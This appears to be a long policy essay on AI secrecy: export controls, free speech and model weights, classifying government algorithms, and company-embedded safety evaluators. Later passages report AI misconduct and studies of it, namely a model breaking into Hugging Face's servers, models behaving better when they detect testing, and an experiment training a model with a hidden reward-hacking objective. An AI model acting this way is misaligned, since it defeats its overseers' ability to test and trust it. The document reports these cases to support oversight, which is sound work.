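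Legally, Americans could still use both models. But a restriction on foreigners becomes a ban on everyone if the company can't check nationality, so the department had in effect taken both models off the domestic market for more than two weeks. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge decided whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

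In November, the department issued a general rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule controls the machines that run models, which may be the only practical way to restrict a model whose weights are already public. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, notes that people can take open-source software without a transaction that the government could block. But a foreign company that has downloaded a very large model still needs powerful chips to run it for many customers.

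### Free speech

Congress could pass a law to fill these gaps, but the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what it could do. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

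*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) is a rare case in which the government won a court order blocking publication. Howard Morland had written a magazine article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, using interviews and public sources. The magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy to check its accuracy, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop the article from being published.

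Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but it contained important ideas that he could not find in public sources, and he thought they could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on "blind alleys". He also didn't think the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

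This argument is powerful when the danger is well established. Otherwise, officials could use it to suppress almost anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Warren had sworn statements from experts, including the physicist Hans Bethe, who believed that scientists outside the weapons programme didn't know the design. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

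In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), by contrast, a panel of appeals judges ruled against the government. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student, and the government told him he needed an export licence to publish it. The panel ruled that source code is speech when cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. It struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials too much discretion and had too few procedural safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. Other courts can therefore draw on the opinion, as they can on Warren's ruling, but they don't have to follow either.

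Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use these cases to predict how courts would treat limits on AI. They think training code is probably speech, because people write and discuss it, but weights probably are not, because they are billions of numbers that instruct a machine and nobody reads them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, takes a similar view. An article in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models deserve full protection because they are models of human expression.

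A model's answers may be speech even if its weights aren't. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that companies make editorial choices when they train a model. On this view, an order that shuts down a chatbot restricts its users' rights as well as its developer's.

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat different restrictions differently. Classifying private AI research would be a prior restraint, like the one the government sought against *The Progressive*, so officials would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 2025, they saw no demonstration of AI causing destruction on that scale. OpenAI's models have since broken into Hugging Face's servers, which makes the danger less speculative, but officials would still have to show what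 harm a particular paper would do.

Requiring a licence to release a model would be easier to defend. If a court saw the licence as a restraint on speech, the government would have to set clear standards, decide promptly, allow review by a judge, and bear the burden of justifying any refusal. Lutnick's letter would probably have failed this test, since it gave Anthropic no specific reason and no published standard to meet. A court might instead decide that the government was regulating what a program does, not what it expresses. Judges have often upheld controls on software for that reason, and in 2008 a judge let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software.

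Nobody knows whether courts would treat model weights as speech, so *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights. This is a sensible precaution because clear standards and prompt review would help developers even if courts decided that weights were not speech.

Courts may not settle the question soon because governments often change their rules before a final ruling. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a dispute over files for 3-D-printed guns, the government argued that the speech claims were moot because it no longer controlled the files under arms-export rules. Officials can therefore restrict something for weeks or years without a court deciding whether they had the power to do so.

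### The dispute over cryptography

The closest historical parallel began in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency (NSA) was used to being almost alone in cryptography research. In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to an engineering society to warn that publishing such research might break arms-export law. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyer had advised it in case the government prosecuted.

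In 1978, the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors. After public protests, it lifted both orders within months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with researchers. In 1981, a study group that included mathematicians and computer scientists recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraints would harm research.

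The arrangement gave the NSA early notice of new work without a court battle, but it couldn't stop determined people from publishing. In 1989, the agency persuaded Xerox not to publish a cipher paper by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, but someone passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. Secrecy also doesn't stop others from making the same discovery. Britain's codebreaking agency had found methods like Diffie and Hellman's in the early 1970s and kept them secret until 1997, when people all over the world were already using the public versions.

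Reviewing papers would probably tell officials less about AI than it did about cryptography, because the cryptographers were mostly academics who wanted to publish, while leading AI companies already hide their best training methods from competitors. But a leaked AI method may be less useful to an outsider than a leaked cipher, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips.

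### Proposals to restrict models or inspect them

Mark and Scher suggest classifying sensitive AI research much as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research. The history of the atomic bomb partly supports this. In 1940, physicists in the US chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But only a small group knew the American result. AI researchers work in many countries and build on each other's published papers, so foreign researchers would still be free to find a method that the US had classified. Classification could also stop American academics from discussing the method's flaws.

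Controlling the release of models has wider support. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It warned that treating every narrow weakness as grounds for withdrawal would stop all new releases, because nobody can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass. The case for acting beforehand is much stronger for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall them after release.

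Other proposals would require companies to show their models to the government. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers of advanced models join a federal testing programme and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and weights.

Even strict rules on release would not cover models that companies use only internally. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 these undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Companies need time to train a new model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run, but their own staff can use it in the meantime. For example, OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. Lutnick's letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic's foreign staff could have kept using a stronger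 successor. Some reports suggested that one finished training in late June.

The institute, which supports the Trump administration's controls, suggests three ways to deal with this. Officials could extend the voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 to undisclosed models. The president could require companies to give agencies access to any model that matches or beats their best existing one on the government's classified tests. Or companies could regularly report their models' test scores, computing power use and known weaknesses.

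The institute worries most that a foreign government might steal a model before US officials know it exists, leaving them no time to prepare defences. Required access would give them that time, but each agency that held a copy would be another place to steal it from. Reports would carry less risk, though officials would have to trust companies to test their own models properly. The public would learn nothing from either unless the government published what it learned. For now, officials know least about developers that have never released a model, such as Safe Superintelligence, the company that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started.

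## Is an AI algorithm enough like a classified document to be withheld as one?

US officials may classify a document if they can describe how disclosing it would damage national security. Disclosing some algorithms would do similar damage. By this argument, officials should be able to withhold those algorithms on the same terms.

Executive Order 13526 covers information in any form, so a government-owned model can be classified, just as a memo can. Withholding the model on the same terms as a memo is harder to justify, because the rules for redacting, reviewing and eventually releasing secrets depend on somebody being able to read what is secret.

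### The case for treating them alike

A border agency might score arriving travellers for terrorism risk partly by whether their phones have contacted a certain foreign number. Publishing the features used in the score would reveal facts that an official would readily classify if they appeared in a memo: that the agency can see such calls (a method), whose number it is watching (a target), and perhaps who supplies the records (a source). The number's owner would then switch phones to avoid detection.

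Releasing the model could do more harm than releasing the memo. A terrorist group with a copy could score thousands of invented travellers in private, then recruit a courier who resembles the ones with the lowest scores. If the agency trained the model on intelligence reports, the weights might also contain passages from them, just as Llama's weights contain most of a Harry Potter novel.

*Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a guide to classification written under an earlier executive order, describes other ways technical information helps an adversary. It can show that something is possible, how to do it, or where the US is weak. In the guide's example, a warhead cost the US about $10 million to develop, but an adversary who knew which approach had worked could have developed it for about $2 million. Keeping such information secret gives the US lead time, and a new method for training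 a targeting model might deserve secrecy for the same reason.

The guide also explains how officials apply the damage test. They identify the specific damage, decide whether it is reasonable to expect it, and usually weigh it against the benefits of leaving the information open. The order then in force didn't require this weighing, but the guide recommends it. The guide also takes a narrow view of national security, which excludes harm to the nation's general welfare. A model that only catches people smuggling untaxed cigarettes would therefore fail the test, even if disclosing it would help the smugglers.

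### Secret facts and secret rules

Many classified documents report facts, such as where a submarine is. An algorithm that selects travellers for questioning applies a rule to everyone who arrives, and people have stronger grounds to object to secret rules than to secret facts. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, points out that we let a judge seal a particular search warrant but would not accept secret law on when the police may search.

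Manes counts as law any general rule that officials treat as binding on their own conduct, whatever they call it. An instruction to question every traveller who scores above 0.8 would qualify. The weights are less obviously law, because no official reads or consciously follows them. But they determine who scores above 0.8, so a traveller who knew only the instruction would learn very little. An agency might reply that the score is just advice, which is fair if officers often overrule it but not if they almost never do.

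Goitein (2016) argues in *The New Era of Secret Law* that secret law does more harm than other secrets because it lasts longer and covers more situations, and because people can't ask their representatives to change a rule they have never heard of. From 2006, the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance secretly let the National Security Agency collect phone records in bulk, under a statute that covered only relevant ones. In 2012, the Senate voted 54 to 37 against an amendment on disclosing the court's significant opinions. Edward Snowden leaked the programme's existence the next year, and in 2015 Congress required the government to publish such opinions, with redactions or in summary where necessary.

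Manes doesn't think every rule has to be public. One of his standard examples of a rule that people could exploit is tax officials' guidance on whom to audit. But he would accept the risk of exploitation as a reason for secrecy only if the activity is especially easy to evade, evasion would seriously undermine it, and knowing the particular rule would help people evade it. US customs officers' power to copy travellers' hard drives is public, even though a criminal can respond by leaving the laptop at home.

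He judges secret rules by how much they affect the public, how far they depart from what people would expect from published law, how much detail the government reveals, how long the secrecy lasts, and how many other officials know. A secret model that picks people for military drones to kill would raise a great deal of concern, while one that schedules the drones' repairs would raise little.

Goitein believes general rules should rarely need redaction, because they don't name targets or sources. This is persuasive for written regulations but less so for models, since the phone-number feature identifies a target within the rule itself. The objection to secret law therefore weakens the case for hiding a model's purpose and the limits on it, but it doesn't show that an agency must publish every feature.

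The US government kept secret its criteria for adding people to the no-fly list and removing them. According to Koppuzha (2017), a court eventually forced it to tell people that they were on the list and why, but they still had no right to a hearing. People flagged by an algorithm could receive the same kind of notice.

### Redacting, dating and judging a model

An official can black out a paragraph that names an informant and release the rest of the document. Nobody can reliably redact a large neural network this way, because a single fact may affect millions of numerical weights and each weight helps produce many different outputs. Deleting some of the weights might ruin the model without removing the secret. This strengthens the case for withholding the weights, since the agency has no safe portion to release. But officials can still redact the legal memo and test report that accompany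 the model, as they would other documents.

A simple weighted sum is an intermediate case. An agency could publish 40 features with their weights and withhold the ten that come from secret sources, but readers would try to guess the missing ones. Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, warns that China and Russia could train language models on leaked and released US documents to do this. Even a blacked-out passage helps with guessing, because it shows the length of the hidden text. Klein suggests a Canadian practice that replaces the text with a general description in square brackets. A border agency could list a secret feature as "[information about the traveller's contacts]". Klein reports no tests of how accurate such guesses are, but language models have improved greatly since 2024, so the danger is more plausible now.

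US rules also require officials to review most classified documents for release after 25 years, though secrets can last much longer. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Congress Kept NSA Report Outside FOIA* describes a ruling that let the National Security Agency withhold a report on the USS Liberty, a navy ship, after nearly six decades. An agency might replace an AI model after a year or two, and researchers elsewhere might discover the same method even sooner, ending the agency's lead. The legal scholar Dakota Rudesill has proposed that secret laws expire or become public after about four years, according to the Scholars Strategy Network (2016). That limit would suit most AI models better than 25 years.

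Some of a model's secrets could still matter after it is replaced, however. The replacement may use many of the same features, and an informant's name in the old weights would be dangerous for as long as the informant lived. Methods of extracting memorized text may improve after the agency has published the weights. So the short life of models is a reason to release their thresholds and design methods sooner than documents, but it may not justify releasing weights trained on secret reports sooner.

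The greatest practical difference is how to judge the damage from disclosure. An official decides whether to classify a document by reading it, and a judge who doubts the decision can read it too. A judge who opened a file of weights would see only numbers. To estimate the damage, the agency could give several teams different amounts of information and count how often each gets an imaginary smuggler past the system. If teams succeeded 30% of the time with a general description, 32% with the list of features, and 90% with the weights, the agency would have a strong case for withholding the weights but a weak one for withholding the features.

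Such tests could help check claims based on the mosaic theory, which holds that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. In *Halperin v. CIA*, judges let the agency conceal how much it had paid in legal fees because the figure might help someone identify a secret operation. The law professor Schulhofer objects in *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act* that nobody can disprove such claims. An agency can measure whether a disclosure about a model helps people evade the model, though it is harder to measure what a foreign intelligence service would learn by combining the disclosure with secrets it already has.

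Using an algorithm also reveals some of how it works, whereas a document can sit in a safe for years. A smuggling ring can send harmless couriers through an airport and note which ones officers stop. If anyone can learn the features an algorithm uses this way, keeping them secret protects less, and an agency should account for that when it estimates the damage from disclosure.

### The double black box

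The public tolerates classification partly because people such as members of Congress, judges, inspectors and government lawyers read the secrets on its behalf. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the White House on national security law, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes these overseers less effective. Secrecy already prevents the public from seeing what an agency is doing, and AI is so complex that even the overseers can't see how a system reaches its results.

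The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book, says a government lawyer may be unable to discover what data a contractor used to train a model, or whether an agency collected some of it without a required warrant. It also says engineers gain power over operations by choosing what the system should prioritise. Even without AI, intelligence officials once misunderstood how surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that was supposed to supervise them. After a mistaken drone strike, outsiders may not know which agency was responsible, and with AI the agency itself may not know whether to blame the data, the design or the operator. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability". In a talk for the UVA Law School Foundation, she said leaks are also a weaker check on AI, because few newspaper readers could understand a leaked algorithm the way they can a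 leaked memo.

This is a serious objection to treating algorithms like documents, because secrecy does more harm than it used to if the insiders can't understand what they are reading. But the problem varies between systems. A lawyer can learn to read a weighted sum, and can demand test results for a neural network that nobody can fully explain.

Deeks accepts that agencies often classify information for good reason, and doesn't want them to publish everything. In *Predicting Enemies*, Deeks (2018) urged the military to disclose how, when, why and on what legal basis it uses predictive algorithms. Her book calls for a law that would restrict high-risk national security AI and require reports to Congress like those on covert action. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) supports more reporting but doubts that the covert action model fits, because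 covert actions are separate events, while a battlefield system may run all day and influence thousands of decisions. Patel also fears that general explanations for the public could be boilerplate.

Patel would add more specific disclosures. A White House memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to make yearly inventories of national security AI that has a high impact on people's rights or safety, but didn't require agencies to publish them. Patel suggests reviewing the inventories for declassification or publishing unclassified summaries. An article in Just Security, written before the memorandum, proposed similar reviews for legal memos, impact assessments and studies of how well systems work, along with annual reports on error rates. As an example of what a good inventory might reveal, it cited the FBI's use of AI to score tips from the public, which the FBI's published privacy assessment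 of the system didn't mention.

Both articles cite the surveillance court's opinions as evidence that agencies can publish more than they claim. The opinions often explain how a programme works and where it broke the rules, with operational details blacked out. But a duty to publish only helps if the government obeys it. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the Trump administration of breaking the law to conceal misconduct in a surveillance programme. An agency that dislikes what its AI inventory shows could also break the law to hide it.

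### How much does a secrecy marking prove?

Even people who have run the classification system say it hides too much. Hathaway's *Secrecy's End* cites estimates that officials have wrongly marked between 50% and 90% of classified material. William Leonard, a former director of the office that oversees classification, said that more than half of the information shouldn't be classified, even though it may meet the criteria. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency, recalled receiving a Merry Christmas email marked Top Secret.

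These figures are the judgements of experienced people, not the results of an audit of randomly chosen documents, and they don't cover AI models, so they don't show that half of all secret algorithms should be public. They do show that a classification marking is poor evidence of danger, particularly as the system gives officials much more reason to classify than not to. Hathaway argues that overclassification also harms security, because agencies keep useful information from one another. For example, one agency might keep using a faulty model because another had classified the test that exposed the fault.

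Few defenders of secrecy deny that officials classify too much. Klein quotes Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, as saying that overclassification undermines public trust. The defenders' better arguments are about the risks of the US being more open than its rivals. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, told senators in 1945 that if the US shared its knowledge and other countries didn't, they would eventually get ahead. His argument supports protecting a new method of building models, but it applies much less to figures on how often a border system stops innocent people.

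Defenders of secrecy also say legal reasoning can be impossible to separate from operational details. According to David Kris, a former Justice Department official whom Manes quotes, intelligence agencies believed for years that they couldn't reveal the legal reasoning behind bulk phone surveillance without harming national security. After Snowden's leaks, the government released many of the surveillance court's opinions in redacted form. Much of the reasoning could evidently be separated from the operational details, though some of it may not have been.

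Schulhofer knows of no damage to national security from disclosures under FOIA. He admits that this record is only partly reassuring, because judges have used their powers cautiously. The record doesn't show what would happen if they ordered agencies to release riskier material.

### Ending a case or reviewing a record

Someone who sues the government over a secret algorithm could face the state secrets privilege, which is much more drastic than a FOIA exemption. Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* traces its two forms to Supreme Court decisions. Under *Totten* (1876), a court must dismiss a case whose subject is itself a state secret. Under *Reynolds* (1953), the government can keep particular pieces of evidence out of a case. Schulhofer compares the privilege with FOIA's exemption for classified information:

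| | State secrets privilege | FOIA |
|---|---|---|
| **Person suing wants** | Compensation or an order to stop | Records |
| **Government can protect** | Anything a senior official certifies as too sensitive | Properly classified parts, identified section by section |
| **Judge reading the secrets** | Discouraged by precedent | Allowed, though many judges avoid it |
| **If the government succeeds** | The evidence stays out, and the case may end | The agency still releases what it can separate |

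The government has already used a national security privilege to defeat a lawsuit over software. The suit accused it of infringing a patent and copyright in a program for identifying objects, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*.

Some judges resist the government's claims of state secrets privilege. Gulet Mohamed, an American who was stranded in Kuwait at 19 because he was on the no-fly list, challenged his inclusion on it. In 2014, Judge Anthony Trenga refused to dismiss the case and said the privilege was "not a doctrine of sovereign immunity", The Intercept (2014) reported. Trenga also found that the government had not adequately justified withholding 28 documents. The government insisted that he was wrong, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Views State Secrets Too Narrowly, Govt Says*.

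The government asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges must use the secret evidence to settle who is right before dismissing a state-secrets case, Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026) explains. In April 2026, the justices instead set aside the lower court's ruling and sent the case, which concerned FBI surveillance and religious discrimination, back to a trial judge to consider new facts (Mealey's *High Court Sends FBI's State Secrets Privilege Case Back To District Court* (2026)).

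The privilege is a bad fit for algorithms used to assess people. A traveller who sues over repeated searches is challenging the same rule the government wants to keep secret. If the court dismisses the case, officers can keep applying the rule without any judge having checked it. FOIA's approach is better, provided courts treat each part of a system as a separate record and, for the weights, expect test results instead of a page-by-page index. But a traveller who wins under FOIA gets only records, and the searches can continue.

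A third law, the Classified Information Procedures Act, may offer a better way to handle such a lawsuit. Klein explains that in criminal trials, it lets the government replace secret evidence with a summary if the summary leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. A border agency could tell a traveller that the system had matched him to someone with a similar name, without revealing where that person's name came from. Congress would probably have to extend the law to civil cases first.

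### A border-screening system, part by part

The Intercept (2018) reported that the US Department of Homeland Security was paying a company called DataRobot to develop models similar to the system imagined above. The models would identify high-risk air passengers, and the department planned to give the software to foreign airports. Suppose the imaginary agency screens 10 million travellers a year using their bookings, travel histories and some intelligence reports, and questions everyone who scores above 0.8.

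Disclosing that the system exists would do almost no damage. Terrorists already expect airports to screen passengers, and officers question people in plain view. A technology's existence can be its most important secret if nobody thought it possible, but scoring travellers isn't a surprising idea. The agency might have a case for hiding a surprising ability, such as matching travellers to phone calls.

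The agency should also publish its legal basis, including which statute it relies on, how long officers can hold someone, and how to complain. None of this shows a smuggler how to get a lower score. If the legal memo names a foreign government that secretly supplies data, the agency can black out the name.

Error rates need more care. Suppose 100 of the 10 million travellers are dangerous, and the agency estimates that the system flags 80 of them along with 1% of everyone else. It then flags about 100,000 innocent people, and only about one flagged traveller in 1,250 is dangerous. Publishing these figures would help the public decide whether the searches are worthwhile, and wouldn't help anyone avoid one. The miss rate is a little more sensitive, since a plotter would learn that one in five dangerous travellers gets through. An overall rate is still too vague to guide an attack, but plotters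 could use separate rates for each airport to choose where to go.

Only some of the features pass the damage test. The agency has a reason to hide any feature that a plotter can easily change, such as whether a ticket is one-way. Nationality is a harder case, because a traveller can't change it but a terrorist group can recruit someone with a different passport. On balance the agency should disclose that it uses nationality, because the effect on innocent people is large and the group could probably work it out by watching whom officers stop. The agency should keep the phone-number feature classified for as long as the source is useful. It can also keep the current threshold secret and publish old ones after a few months.

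The case for secrecy is strongest for the weights, because a group could use them to search for the safest courier, they may contain parts of the intelligence reports, and the agency can't redact them. Publishing them would give the public some ability to check the system for itself, but it could learn much of what it needs from error rates and independent tests. When the agency retires the model, it should review the decision to withhold the weights by testing whether they help people evade the new model and whether anyone can extract secret text from them.

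The intelligence reports in the training data are already classified documents, so they need no analogy. Publishing the travellers' bookings, however, would mainly harm the travellers, so the agency should withhold them from the public to protect privacy, not mark them Secret. Each traveller could then ask to see their own record and correct it if, for example, it included a stranger's trips.

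## Can an AI system be checked without being made public?

If a border agency publishes its AI system's error rates but keeps the weights secret, the public has to trust the figures unless someone else can check them. De Laat would give that job to oversight bodies. How well they do it depends on what they are allowed to see, what they can tell the public, and whether the organisation they check can dismiss them.

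### Reports with parts blacked out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights and respond to incidents. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

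*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) lets developers redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

These rules don't require a developer to send the full text to anyone. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The Attorney General could presumably demand the text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

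Large AI developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary with the names removed.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so the definition does not cover a model that wrongly refuses loans to thousands of people.

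Outsiders can hold a company to its framework if the framework is published. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards it had promised in its published framework. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published that promise. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

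New York's RAISE Act originally gave the state stronger inspection powers. The version signed in December 2025 required large developers to show unredacted safety plans to the state's homeland security division and Attorney General, and to pay for an independent audit every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It allowed redactions in public copies for much the same reasons as California, and to protect the privacy of employees and customers.

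Lawmakers then rewrote the act to bring it closer to California's. The final version does not require third-party audits but still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is still untested. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new state office can write detailed rules under the act.

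The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives a regulator much more to read. Its transparency and copyright chapters are open to all providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission describes its safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The drafters assumed that there would be about 5 to 15 such providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

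Companies that sign the safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office unredacted copies of their safety framework and a report on each model. They publish only summaries, and only where the public needs them to assess or reduce a serious risk. They can omit from the summaries anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The public may therefore see less than it would in California, but an official can compare the summary with the original.

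The AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying rules for new models in 2026 and gains it for older ones in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Meta refused to sign the code, but the act still applies to it.

A case from August 2026 shows why it matters that someone reads both the public and private versions of a report. In its public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from other numbers in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence wasn't false, but few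 readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

### Inspectors inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

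METR published its first results three weeks later. Its staff had spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

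METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

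Redaction doesn't always remove this much important evidence. Earlier in 2026, METR studied whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where marked in the text. The difference may arise because an evaluator can describe how an agent misbehaved without revealing how the company trained it, whereas evidence about the speed of research consists largely of facts a competitor would want.

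In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, which analyses the insides of models (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise describes the lab's access as not comparable to an employee's.

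The terms differ from one evaluator to another:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Eleven weeks | Six weeks | Four months |
| **Access** | Much like an employee's | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| **What the company may redact** | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
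| **Further limit** | None announced | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

All three evaluators may explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce can ask for more access during its visit and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group with authority over the company will read them.

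The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because these models are often the most capable and the public has no other way to learn about them. Apollo's rule about staff is easier to defend, since an employee may be mistaken or may not speak for the company. But the rule lets OpenAI keep an embarrassing fact out of a report by declining to confirm it, unless Apollo finds the evidence elsewhere. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose that it did.

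Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but argued that it fell short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said by early December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might prevent a definite conclusion.

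In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. As with ordinary software, a delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that a company has broken its own safety rules, because publishing that doesn't help an attacker.

### What testers miss from outside

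Companies could avoid these arguments by giving evaluators only black-box access to a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what such tests would miss. A model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside receives a copy. Apollo argues that the problem behind OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use, and evaluators cannot learn this by prompting the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

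Apollo hopes to do more embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But an experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, supports it. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from the programs that rate models' answers during training, including by exploiting those programs' known biases. They asked four teams that didn't know the aim to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data discovered the aim, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

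One team's failure is weak evidence, because a more skilful team might have succeeded. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show how well a team would have done with only one. But it does suggest that a regulator should ask for both, since searching the data was one of the methods that worked.

### Judges, regulators and cleared committees

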